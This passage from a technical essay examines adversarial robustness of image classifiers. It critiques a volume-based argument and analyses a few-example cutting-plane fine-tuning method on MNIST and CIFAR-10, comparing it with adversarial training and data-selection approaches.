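4. A higher R(x) makes an attacker less likely to succeed.

They conclude that the number of examples needed for an improvement may be manageable, but may still be large. They also report that one example per label helped in their experiments. That result could hold even if this argument is wrong.

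Step 4 can fail even with only two input features. Suppose that, in the square around (0.5, 0.8) with ε = 0.1, one classifier is wrong only where x₁ is below 0.41, which is 5% of the square. Another is wrong only in a smaller square of side 0.02 centred on (0.48, 0.80), which is 1%. The second classifier has the higher R, 0.99 against 0.95, so it counts as strictly more robust. But an attacker can fool it by moving the input only 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the first.

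### Easy to attack, yet almost all correct

With more input dimensions, the fraction of the ball that a classifier gets right becomes a much less reliable measure of its safety. Suppose a classifier of 784-pixel images has two labels and linear scores with equal weights, so the gap between the scores falls by the same amount d for each unit that any pixel darkens. Let the gap at the clean image be 392dε. If an attacker darkens every pixel by ε/2, half the budget, the gap falls by 784 × d × ε/2 = 392dε and reaches zero, the point where the answer changes.

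Now change each pixel by an independent random amount between −ε and ε. The answer changes only if the average change is −ε/2 or lower, and that almost never happens because the increases and decreases largely cancel. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of m independent quantities, each confined to a range of width w, falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most

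exp(−2mt²/w²)

Here t = ε/2 and w = 2ε, so the probability is at most exp(−98), or about 3 in 10⁴³, and is below 10⁻¹³⁹ by a sharper bound of the same kind. R(x) is almost exactly one even though the input is easy to attack. Removing all the adversarial examples in this ball would raise R(x) by less than 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, each coordinate has a small effect but the total can outweigh the classifier's margin.

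Step 1 can't hold for any linear classifier with two labels. If some change to the input makes the answer wrong, the opposite change widens the gap between the two labels' scores and leaves the answer right, so the classifier is correct on at least half the ball.

Even a low random error rate means that an input is very easy to attack. In the example, the average of 784 random changes has a standard deviation of ε/√(3 × 784), or about ε/48. For random changes to cause errors 1% of the time, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, and an attacker could reach it with less than 5% of the budget.

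### Random and worst-case errors in trained networks

Neural networks aren't linear, so step 1 could still be true of them. Zhao and Kronqvist note that computing R(x) exactly is intractable, but it is easy to estimate. A thousand random points from the ball give R(x) to within about three percentage points.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, made estimates of this kind for 229 trained networks. They drew 100 random points from the ball around each test image that a network classified correctly. These are the results for one network design on CIFAR-10, again with ε = 8/255:

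| Training | Average share of the ball classified correctly | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| With uniform random noise | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| With PGD examples | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The ordinary network has no robustness against AutoAttack, yet it misclassifies only 2.36% of the ball's volume on average. At most about 2.4% of these images can therefore have an R below 0.01, so Step 1 is false for this network, at least on test images.

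The second row is a more direct test of whether correcting more of the ball helps. Training on random noise removed almost two thirds of the misclassified volume, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at zero. The linear example may explain why. For a photograph with 3,072 numbers and equal weights, an attacker needs about 2.1% of the budget when the random error rate is 2.36%, and about 2.5% when it is 0.88%. That makes no practical difference to an attacker who can use the whole budget. Training on PGD examples corrected only half a percentage point more of the volume than training on noise did, but it protected almost half the test images.

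The same pattern appears on MNIST with a much larger ball (ε = 0.3). In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), an ordinarily trained network correctly classified 98.82% of randomly changed images but only 0.01% of images attacked with PGD.

The share of the ball that a classifier gets right can rise while its accuracy under attack falls. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, train on randomly sampled adversarial examples and give less weight to the most extreme ones. Compared with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, their method raised accuracy under strong random noise from 77.03% to 80.62%, but lowered accuracy under PGD attack from 45.80% to 32.53%.

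Step 1 holds for some networks if the ball is large enough. At a radius of 0.12, nearly four times 8/255, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in *PRBench* classified only 47% of the average ball correctly. On CINIC-10, a larger collection of photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network of the same design was right in 67% of the ball at 8/255 and in 1.3% at 0.12. So whether a non-robust network has a low R(x) depends on the network, the data and ε, and a successful attack doesn't show whether R(x) is low.

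### How far random errors predict nearby mistakes

The two kinds of error are related, though. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) measured the relationship for Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount, drawn independently from a bell curve, to each pixel. For a linear classifier with two labels, the straight-line distance to the nearest mistake is exactly σz, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the error rate under the noise (2.33 for 1%).

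With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest mistake is 0.23 away. The noise moves a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 5.54, over twenty times as far. Noise has to be so much larger than an attack to do the same damage because its typical length grows with the square root of the number of pixels, while the distance to the nearest mistake doesn't depend on the number of pixels for a given σ and error rate.

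Ford and colleagues then tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest mistake. For most images, the distance to that mistake was close to the linear prediction. In one ImageNet example, a network misclassified a photograph of a panda as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time under noise with σ = 0.08. The linear formula predicted that the nearest such mistake would be 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any wrong label found a mistake only 0.024 away.

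They conclude that it is unsurprising to find adversarial examples so close, given how often these networks fail in noise. They also found that training on noise and training on attacks each improved, on average, both performance in noise and the distance to the nearest mistake. Noise training improved performance in noise more, and adversarial training increased the distance more. The increase is compatible with the zeros in the table, because the larger distance can still be much smaller than ε.

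The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality relates the volume of errors to their distance for any classifier, linear or not. If a share p of the noisy copies of an image are mistakes, at least half of the noisy copies are within σz of a mistake, where z is the value a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For half of them to be more than 0.5 away when σ = 0.1, the error rate has to be below about 3 in ten million. A tiny error volume is therefore necessary for robustness around typical noisy images, but the linear example shows that it isn't sufficient for robustness around the clean image.

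Ordinary sampling can't measure volumes this small. If none of 100 random points is misclassified, the true error rate could still be almost 3%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention an estimator by Webb and colleagues for cases where errors are very rare. It uses multilevel splitting, which turns one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. The method samples random points, keeps the 10% with the smallest score gaps, and makes new random points with gaps no larger than the largest it kept. It repeats this until some points have a gap of zero or less. If that takes forty levels, the estimated error rate is about 1 in 10⁴⁰, even though the probability estimated at each level is never below about one in ten.

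### How little one neighbourhood covers

Step 3 fails even where R(x) really is near zero. The cube that one corrective example protects covers at most a fraction (r/ε)ᵐ of the ball:

| r/ε | One digit (m = 784) | One photograph (m = 3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10⁻²³⁶ | 10⁻⁹²⁵ |
| 0.9 | 10⁻³⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ |
| 0.99 | 0.04% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.999 | 46% | 4.6% |

Even a neighbourhood with 99% of the radius of a digit's ball covers less than a thousandth of the ball's volume. These figures assume the example is at the centre. FGSM puts the example at a corner of the ball, where half of the neighbourhood's range in every coordinate lies outside the ball. There, even a neighbourhood with r = ε covers only 10⁻²³⁶ of the ball's volume.

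Suppose a network is wrong almost everywhere in one digit's ball, and we want to correct just 1% of the volume by covering it with corrective examples. With r = ε/2, this takes at least 10²³⁴ examples, which is a hundredth of the number needed for the full guarantee but just as unmanageable.

If a handful of corrective examples has a large effect, that effect must come from the changed weights, which alter the scores throughout the ball and around other inputs, rather than from the protected neighbourhoods. In the linear example with 784 pixels, adding slightly more than 392dε to the true label's score corrects the worst corner and makes the whole ball safe, although the neighbourhood that the covering argument guarantees around that corner may be a negligible part of the ball. The same addition lowers the gap of every input whose true label is the other one. The volume argument doesn't predict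 how far such a change will spread or whether it will help.

### When most of the ball is enough

The volume share is the right measure if nobody is choosing the changes. Suppose a faulty sensor adds an independent, uniformly distributed error to each pixel in the linear example. Even if the classifier had processed a billion copies of that image every second since the Big Bang, the chance of a single mistake would be less than 1 in 10¹¹². An engineer who faces only this fault can ignore the adversarial examples.

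This is called probabilistic robustness. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts the usual question of whether the ball contains an adversarial example with that of what proportion of the ball is adversarial. That proportion depends on which random changes we expect. If a change in brightness triggered the fault in the linear example, shifting all the pixels by the same random amount between −ε and ε would cause a mistake a quarter of the time. Sampling uniformly from the ball would almost never produce such a shift.

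Robey and colleagues train a classifier to label an input correctly under all but a share ρ of random changes to it. They draw random changes to each training input and minimise the average loss over the worst share ρ of them. On CIFAR-10, their network was right under at least 99% of the random changes for 88.55% of test images, against 79.17% with ordinary training and 82.32% with PGD training. Its accuracy on unchanged images was 93.82%, almost as high as with ordinary training, whereas PGD training lowered it to 84.38%. However, its accuracy under a PGD attack was 0.71%.

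Zhang, Wang and colleagues dispute the comparison because it counts images that the network misclassifies even when they are unchanged. When they counted only images that each network classified correctly, 98.01% passed the same test with PGD training, against 92.56% with Robey and colleagues' method. They suggest there may be little practical need for special training against random changes, since adversarial training also improves robustness to them.

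But someone worried about random faults also cares about images that the network gets wrong to begin with. Multiplying these percentages by each network's ordinary accuracy gives roughly the share of all test images that pass, which is about 82% for PGD training, 83% for Robey and colleagues' method and 85% for ordinary training. Training on random noise does best, at about 89%, and takes a tenth as long as PGD training.

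There are also theoretical reasons why robustness is easier to achieve when a few errors are tolerated. Robey and colleagues analyse two classes of inputs that form round Gaussian clouds, with changes to the inputs limited by straight-line distance. For any fixed tolerance ρ above zero, the best linear classifier's failure rate exceeds the best possible ordinary error rate by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, whereas with no tolerance the difference doesn't shrink.

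This is because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. With m = 784 and ρ = 1%, the classifier only has to withstand a perturbation of about 8% of ε towards the boundary. Because this requirement is so weak, meeting it reduces accuracy only slightly but also gives little protection against an attacker.

Tolerance can also reduce the number of training inputs needed. For any ρ₀ below one half, Robey and colleagues construct a class of classifiers for which full robustness takes a number of training inputs proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀), while a constant number is enough if the learner may ignore a share ρ₀ of the changes. Ignoring one change in a million reduces the number by a factor of about 20, and this factor grows without limit as ρ₀ shrinks. However, they choose the class to suit ρ₀, so the result shows that a large reduction is possible, but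 not that it occurs for image classifiers.

*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) shows that for some classes with a finite VC dimension, no learner that must return a classifier from the class can reliably match the best one at a given ρ, however many training inputs it has. Such a learner can succeed if the best classifier is judged at a slightly stricter tolerance, much as a slightly larger radius helped with worst-case robustness.

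## The experiment with one adversarial example per label

Zhao and Kronqvist fine-tuned three small image classifiers using as few as ten corrective examples, one for each label. Two of the three became far better at withstanding PGD. The volume argument can't explain this, so judging the result requires looking at how the algorithm changes the weights, where the ten examples came from and how strong the final attacks were.

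### Solving the correction problem with straight lines

The correction problem is to find the smallest change to the weights that gives every corrective example a gap of at least δ without raising the training loss. Both conditions depend on the weights in a complicated way, so the algorithm replaces each with a linear approximation that is accurate near the weights at which it is computed.

At the original weights ŵ, the condition for one corrective example and one rival label becomes

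gap at ŵ + (w − ŵ) · (gradient of the gap at ŵ) ≥ δ

where the gradient lists how fast the gap changes with each weight. The condition on the loss becomes

(w − ŵ) · (gradient of the training loss at ŵ) ≤ 0

Minimising ‖w − ŵ‖² under linear conditions is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve to its global optimum. Each example has nine rival labels, so ten examples give 90 conditions on the gaps, and there is one more condition on the loss.

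The real gaps aren't linear, so the solution usually misses its target. The algorithm then computes new approximations at the weights it has just found, adds them to the old ones, and again looks for the closest point to ŵ. Each added condition is called a cut because it removes part of the space of possible weights, which makes this a cutting-plane algorithm. By the 20th round, the program has 20 × 91 = 1,820 conditions for ten examples and 9,020 for fifty.

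To illustrate, suppose a single weight w starts at 0 and a single corrective example has a gap of −0.5 + w − w²/4. To keep the numbers simple, we require only that the gap is not negative.

| Round | Condition added | Solution | True gap there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w ≥ 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.0625 |
| 2 | w ≥ 0.5833 | 0.5833 | −0.0017 |
| 3 | w ≥ 0.5858 | 0.5858 | almost exactly 0 |

This works well because the curve bends downwards. Every tangent to it lies on or above it, so a cut never excludes weights that meet the real condition. Suppose instead that the gap is −0.5 + w + w², which bends upwards. The first cut is again w ≥ 0.5, but the real condition holds from w = 0.366. The cut therefore removes the best solution, and later cuts can't restore it.

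In a neural network the gaps are neither convex nor concave, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to converge. Zhao and Kronqvist acknowledge this and aim only for weights that are clearly better than the originals.

### Choosing from a pool of candidates

In the second example, the full step was too long. Moving only 80% of the way, to w = 0.4, would have given a gap of 0.06. The algorithm therefore tries ten step lengths in every round, from 10% to 100% of the way from ŵ to the new solution. After 20 rounds it has 200 candidates, plus the original network.

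It evaluates each candidate by its loss on the ordinary training data and its total violation. The violation at a corrective example is how far the gap falls below zero, and the total is the sum over all corrective examples. If the total is zero, no rival label scores higher than the true label at any of these examples.

A candidate is Pareto optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The algorithm rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1 and picks the candidate with the smallest value of

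ω × loss + (1 − ω) × violation

With ω = 0 only the violation counts, and a larger ω gives more weight to performance on ordinary images.

When ω is strictly between 0 and 1, the weighted sum never picks a candidate that isn't Pareto optimal, because the candidate that beats it has a smaller sum. Filtering out such candidates can therefore affect the choice only through the rescaling, since a single terrible candidate would squeeze all the others into a small part of the scale. Zhao and Kronqvist, however, believe that the filtering matters more than the exact value of ω.

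For the largest network, the quadratic programs were too slow to solve in full, so in each round the algorithm let only a random fifth of each layer's weights change, along with all the biases. Going over the weights several times per round gave better solutions to the quadratic programs but did not produce better networks.

### The networks and the results

Two of the networks classify MNIST digits and have 40,908 and 162,710 weights. The third, ResNet8, classifies CIFAR-10 photographs and has 174,970 weights. It is a residual network, so some layers' outputs are added to those of later layers. All three first had ten passes of ordinary training.

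To get corrective examples, Zhao and Kronqvist ran PGD on the training images and kept the one to five results with the largest violations for each label, or 10 to 50 in total. The attack took 50 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.1 on MNIST, and three steps of 3/255 with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They ran the algorithm for 20 rounds with ω at 0, 0.2 and 0.4, then measured accuracy on the test images with no attack, under FGSM, and under the same PGD attack.

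The table shows the value of ω that did best under PGD. In the range of 10 to 50 examples, 50 gave the best result on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. The rows marked "added to training" are a baseline in which 50 adversarial examples were simply added to the ordinary training data.

| Network | Corrective examples | Unchanged images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller MNIST | none | 97.81% | 12.38% | 3.74% |
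| | 10 | 97.68% | 59.80% | 43.56% |
| | 50 | 97.82% | 70.83% | 62.39% |
| | 50, added to training | 98.02% | 9.07% | 3.36% |
| Larger MNIST | none | 98.55% | 15.67% | 4.02% |
| | 10 | 98.46% | 61.54% | 45.87% |
| | 50 | 98.46% | 74.77% | 65.94% |
| | 50, added to training | 98.74% | 15.98% | 5.53% |
| ResNet8, CIFAR-10 | none | 82.79% | 33.39% | 30.50% |
| | 10 | 82.20% | 36.71% | 36.36% |
| | 40 | 82.18% | 42.35% | 43.86% |
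| | 50, added to training | 75.54% | 34.87% | 33.00% |

After fine-tuning on ten corrective examples, the larger network correctly classified about 4,200 more of the 10,000 MNIST test images under PGD attack. Its accuracy on unchanged images fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The test images were not used in fine-tuning, so the weight changes must have affected the network's behavior far beyond the ten corrected points.

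The first few examples helped most. For the smaller MNIST network with ω = 0, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.77% with 10 examples to 56.08% with 20, 59.53% with 30, 61.05% with 40 and 62.39% with 50. More examples didn't always help. For the larger network with ω = 0.4, accuracy under PGD fell from 45.87% with 10 examples to 39.71% with 20. Zhao and Kronqvist suggest that 40 examples did better than 50 on CIFAR-10 because a larger set needs more rounds and they stopped too early.

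These results don't test their theorem. The training loss of the larger MNIST network rose from 0.0197 to 0.0269 with ten examples, although the correction problem doesn't allow any rise. They chose 20 rounds for the MNIST networks because preliminary tests showed that this was enough to bring the total violation below 0.5, rather than to zero. Ten points are also far too few to cover the perturbation balls.

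One of their side experiments bears on whether protected neighbourhoods explain the improvement. They tightened the condition at each corrective example so that, according to the linear approximation, it would also hold for nearby inputs whose pixels differed by at most 0.05 in total. With 50 examples, the violation fell somewhat faster, but accuracy under PGD was about the same. This is only weak evidence that the neighbourhoods matter little, because a total change of 0.05 across 784 pixels is tiny.

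The method was slow, but Zhao and Kronqvist ran it on a laptop without a graphics processor and describe the work as a proof of concept. Fine-tuning took between 44 minutes and 3.3 hours for the smaller MNIST network, 2 to 9 hours for the larger one, and 19 to 30 hours for ResNet8. With 50 examples on the larger MNIST network, the first quadratic program took 30 seconds to solve and the twentieth took 51 minutes. For ResNet8, most of the time went into computing the training loss of the candidates, which took about 4.6 minutes each. Zhao and Kronqvist point out that a computer could evaluate all ten step lengths at once.

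### Ten examples chosen from tens of thousands

The algorithm used only ten adversarial examples, but they were selected after attacking all 60,000 MNIST training images. With 50 steps of PGD per image, that attack takes three million gradient computations, which is still little compared with adversarial training. The paper is motivated by a different situation, in which adversarial examples can take a lot of computation to find, especially with exact solvers. Zhao and Kronqvist therefore want to use few examples, and they assume that someone supplies a small set. Someone with only enough computation to find ten wouldn't have the ten worst out of 60,000.

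The selection may matter a lot. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) describes earlier fine-tuning that used adversarial examples for every training image. An example counted only if the wrong label scored highest by a set margin, and a low margin led to smaller improvements in robustness. This suggests that confidently misclassified examples are more useful than borderline ones. The MNIST experiment did not compare the ten worst examples with ten random ones, which would show how much of its result depends on the selection.

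The baseline isn't a fair test of simply adding adversarial examples to the training data either. Zhao and Kronqvist conclude from it that this approach requires a larger set of adversarial examples. But 50 examples among 60,000 training images are less than 0.1% of the data. With batches of 64 images, only about one batch in 19 contains any of them, so they have almost no influence on the weights. The cutting-plane algorithm, by contrast, treats the same 50 examples as conditions the network has to meet.

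A better baseline would be ordinary gradient training in which the corrective examples make up, say, half of every batch. This might do well because it moves the weights in directions similar to those the cutting-plane algorithm uses. The solution to each quadratic program differs from ŵ by a weighted sum of the gradients of the gaps at the corrective examples and of the training loss. The algorithm's advantage may therefore come mostly from how heavily it counts the corrective examples, rather than from how it solves the problem.

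The baseline also shows how noisy the CIFAR-10 results can be. Its accuracy on unchanged photographs was about seven percentage points lower than the original network's, and 50 extra images among 50,000 can hardly have caused that. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause, so the baseline's gain of 2.5 points under PGD may also be chance. The fine-tuned networks are less affected because they all start from the same trained weights, but the paper reports only one result per setting.

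The choice of ω is a smaller problem, since picking the best of three values by test accuracy only slightly inflates the results. With ω = 0, ten examples give 42.77% and 43.76% on the two MNIST networks and 35.97% on CIFAR-10, and fifty give 62.39% and 64.33% on MNIST and 43.50% on CIFAR-10. Even with the worst choice of ω, ten examples raised the smaller MNIST network's accuracy from 3.74% to 37.95%.

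### Warning signs of a weak attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, includes several ways to notice that an attack is too weak. An attack is probably missing adversarial examples if

- an attack with many steps succeeds less often than one with a single step
- an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds where a gradient-based one fails
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the attack missed
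- doubling the number of steps still makes it succeed more often.

A many-step attack doing worse than a single-step attack is a warning sign, because the many-step attack could always take the single step and then try to improve on it. Either its settings are poor or the gradients point in unhelpful directions.

ResNet8 shows this sign after fine-tuning with 20 or more examples. Its accuracy was then higher under PGD than under FGSM in all twelve settings, by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. The original network and the networks tuned with ten examples did worse under PGD than under FGSM, as expected.

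Sabre, a published defence, had the same problem. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of Sabre's code breaks the defence. Sabre's developers replied that their many-step attacks kept changing images that the classifier already got wrong, which can make the classifier's answer right again.

For ResNet8 there is a simpler possible explanation. Three steps of 3/255 add up to 9/255, just over the ball's radius of 8/255. A pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the ball only if all three steps move it in the same direction. If one step goes the opposite way, the pixel ends up only 3/255 from its original value. FGSM moves pixels the full 8/255 in a single step. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that attacks on CIFAR-10 at this radius generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, and that an attacker who can compute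 100 steps can usually compute 1,000.

The final test also used the same attack that had produced the corrective examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises against relying on such a test, because a defence can adapt to the attack used in training. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* reported this kind of overfitting in earlier methods. With 40 examples and ω = 0, ResNet8 gained 13.4 points under PGD but only 9.0 under FGSM, as one would expect if it had partly adapted to three-step PGD.

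Even the original ResNet8, which had ordinary training, did suspiciously well. It classified 30.50% of the photographs correctly under PGD, whereas the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in *PRBench* had an accuracy of zero under AutoAttack at the same nominal radius. PGD's small number of steps may explain much of this. But Zhao and Kronqvist also normalise the photographs by subtracting each colour's average and dividing by its standard deviation, about 0.2, and they don't say whether the radius of 8/255 applies before or after this step. If it applies after, the attack could change the original pixel values by only about 1.6/255, a fifth of the usual amount.

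The best ResNet8's true robust accuracy is at most 42.35%, the lower of its two results. It would be lower still if the other attack succeeded on any of the images counted in that 42.35%. The paper gives no result for AutoAttack. The gain on CIFAR-10 was modest, and it could shrink a great deal or disappear under a stronger attack.

The MNIST results look much more reliable. Accuracy under PGD is at least eight points lower than under FGSM in every setting, and 50 steps of 0.01 are enough to cross the ball more than twice. A stronger attack would probably lower these accuracies somewhat. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost about four points under an attack with more steps and restarts, although that was at ε = 0.3. A loss of this size would leave most of a 40-point improvement.

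This assumes that the test generated new attacks against each fine-tuned network, which the paper doesn't state outright. If the attacks had targeted the original network instead, the results would mean much less. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 86.0% of PGD examples made by attacking an ordinarily trained copy, but only 50.0% of those made by attacking the network itself.

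Two details suggest that the attacks were run anew for each evaluation. The baseline networks had different weights from the originals but did about as badly under PGD on MNIST, which would be surprising if they had been tested on examples made for another network. Also, with ten examples, the larger MNIST network has identical results for ω = 0.2 and ω = 0.4, except that its accuracy under PGD is 45.73% in one case and 45.87% in the other. Two attacks on the same network could differ this way if they started from different random points.

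For MNIST networks of this size, a verifier could also remove the uncertainty about attacks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presents one that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. It took an average of 136 seconds per image on an adversarially trained network with the same layer widths as the larger MNIST network. At that speed, checking 100 random test images would take about four hours and give the true robust accuracy to within roughly ten percentage points. The time could be quite different for the fine-tuned networks, because it depends on how many units can switch on or off within the ball.

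### Compared with training on attacks throughout

Two earlier papers use networks with the same layer widths as the larger MNIST network and the same ε of 0.1. One is the adversarially trained network that the verifier checked. The other comes from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), which trains a network to minimise an upper bound on the worst loss in each ball, so that the finished network comes with a certificate. The last column of the table gives the share of test images on which each network is proven robust.

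| Training | Unchanged images | PGD | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.55% | 4.02% | – |
| 10 corrective examples | 98.46% | 45.87% | – |
| 50 corrective examples | 98.46% | 65.94% | – |
| PGD examples throughout | 99.04% | 95.90% | 92.79% |
| Upper bound on the worst loss | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |

With 50 corrective examples, PGD still fooled the network on about a third of the test images, compared with about 4% after full adversarial training. Accuracy on unchanged images was also slightly higher with full adversarial training. The researchers ran their own attacks, so small differences between rows mean little, but the difference in PGD's success rate is large. Anyone who can run adversarial training on MNIST has no reason to use the ten examples instead.

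On the other hand, ten fixed examples produced almost half of the improvement from full adversarial training, and fifty produced about two thirds. That is a large improvement for so few examples, although finding them required attacking the whole training set once.

Fine-tuning with 50 examples didn't clearly save computing time. It took nine hours on the laptop, while training with the upper bound took about five hours for 100 passes on one graphics processor. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed, and Zhao and Kronqvist expect that better software could make their method much faster.

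The CIFAR-10 results are harder to compare. ResNet8 reached 43.86% under three steps of PGD, while the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with full adversarial training reached 45.8% under 20 steps, also with ε = 8/255. Their network's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8% when they increased the number of steps from seven to 20. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) reports 49.47% and 54.17% for two adversarially trained networks under 100 steps. Without a result for ResNet8 under a comparable attack, we can't tell how far behind it is.

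Mądry and colleagues found that robustness requires more capacity than ordinary accuracy does, and they used a residual network with layers ten times wider than usual. When they trained very small MNIST networks against PGD at ε = 0.3, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from unchanged images. Fine-tuning a trained network with a few examples, and changing it as little as possible, might avoid this failure, but the experiments with one example per label don't include a network on which adversarial training fails.

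The paper still appears to be a preprint as of December 2026, and there don't seem to be any published replications or direct follow-ups. According to Zhao's university page, the robustness research is completed and Zhao now works on the European energy market. The paper links to a code repository, which other researchers could start from to run the missing tests, including AutoAttack on the fine-tuned networks and a comparison with ten randomly chosen examples.

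## Other experiments with small sets, and why corrections spread

On MNIST, the protection from ten corrective examples spread well beyond their own neighbourhoods. Other researchers have also improved robustness using a few attacked images per batch, a few labelled photographs per class, or a few texts that people wrote to fool a classifier. Most of these experiments still generate a great many adversarial examples or rely on a model already trained on a huge amount of data. But they help explain why correcting a classifier on one input can change its answers on others.

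### A quarter of each batch

Ordinary adversarial training attacks every image in every batch. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack only a quarter of each batch and leave the other images unchanged. Their best method favours images with a score gap near zero, where a small perturbation is most likely to change the network's answer. It draws images at random with weights of about 1/|gap|, so an image with a gap of 0.5 gets ten times the weight of one with a gap of 5. An image with a gap of −5, which the network gets badly wrong, also has little weight.

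They name AutoAttack and PGD with 20 steps as their tests, but the results they report are for PGD with 40 steps:

| Images attacked | MNIST, unchanged | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.98% | 0.00% | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| A random quarter | 97.37% | 88.98% | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| A quarter chosen by gap | 98.11% | 91.25% | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| All | 97.78% | 91.14% | 78.73% | 38.02% |

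Attacking a well-chosen quarter worked as well as attacking everything. A random quarter was nearly as good on MNIST but much worse on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 figures need some caution. The ordinary network kept 11.55% accuracy under the PGD attack, whereas the one in *PRBench* had 0.0% under AutoAttack at the same ε of 8/255, so the PGD attack may have missed some adversarial examples. Attacking a random quarter of the images also gave seven points less accuracy on unchanged images than attacking all of them, although attacking fewer normally raises that accuracy. Results may vary a lot between training runs, and Ye and colleagues give only one figure per method.

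Attacking a quarter of the images should remove about two thirds of the gradient computations, but training time on CIFAR-10 fell by only 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes.

Attacking a quarter of each batch still produces 12,500 new adversarial examples in every pass over CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues don't state the number of passes, but a hundred would produce 1.25 million. The attacked images also change from pass to pass. If they are selected at random, an image has a 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, chance of not being attacked in 20 passes, so nearly all the training images are eventually attacked.

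### Leaving images out

Another approach reduces the pool of images. Researchers often add extra images to adversarial training, with labels guessed by an ordinary network. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, ask how many of these extra images are necessary. They cluster the images by the output of the ordinary network's second-to-last layer. They favour images about equally far from the two nearest cluster centres, since these probably lie near a boundary between labels. They also mix in some others to avoid overfitting to the boundary.

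The CIFAR-10 experiment had 500,000 extra photographs available. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.2% without them, 54.2% with a random 100,000, 57.8% with a selected 100,000 and 58.6% with all of them. Even 5,000 selected photographs, a tenth as many as the original training set, gave an accuracy of 52.9%.

Selection roughly halved the training time, from 28.5 to 14.8 hours, because the smaller set needed about 100 passes instead of 200. But when Ghosh and colleagues used all 500,000 photographs and stopped after 100 passes, they got 57.6%. On this data, nearly all the saving came from stopping early. Selection made more difference with a million computer-generated images, where the selected fifth gave 57.2% and the full set gave 55.9% after 100 passes.

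Removing training images can even improve robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often the network misclassified them during training. Leaving out the 10,000 hardest raised accuracy under a strong adaptive attack from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 87.19% to 84.70%. Leaving out the 10,000 easiest lowered accuracy under attack to 49.71%.

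In another set of runs, they trained on all the images for 90 passes and dropped the hardest tenth for the last 20. That generates 90 × 50,000 + 20 × 45,000 = 5.4 million adversarial examples, only slightly fewer than the 5.5 million generated when no images are dropped.

| Experiment on CIFAR-10 | Passes | Adversarial examples generated |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of each batch | not stated | 12,500 per pass |
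| 100,000 selected extra images | about 100 | 5 million |
| All 500,000 extra images | about 200 | 10 million |
| Hardest tenth dropped after 90 passes | 110 | 5.4 million |

Ghosh and colleagues define a pass as 50,000 images, regardless of the size of the full set. Each example in these experiments takes ten steps of PGD, so five million examples require 50 million gradient computations. The experiment with one example per label needed far fewer, since it attacked each of the 60,000 MNIST training images only once before fine-tuning.

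### Sixteen photographs per class

Some researchers do use few images, but they start from a model already trained on many. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, converts images and texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph with texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning What Not to Learn* that CLIP was trained on about 400 million pairs of images and texts, and they describe models of this type as extremely fragile under attack.

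Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few adjustable lists of numbers and leaves the rest of the model frozen. In adversarial prompt tuning, the trainer attacks the images and adjusts these numbers until the model classifies the attacked images correctly.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, tuned a model's image and text prompts on 16 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their loss rewards correct answers on unchanged images and, separately, agreement between the answers on unchanged and attacked versions of the same image. The 16,000 photographs are only about 1% of ImageNet, but on collections of photographs not used in the tuning, the model was about as robust as with an earlier method that tuned on all of ImageNet.

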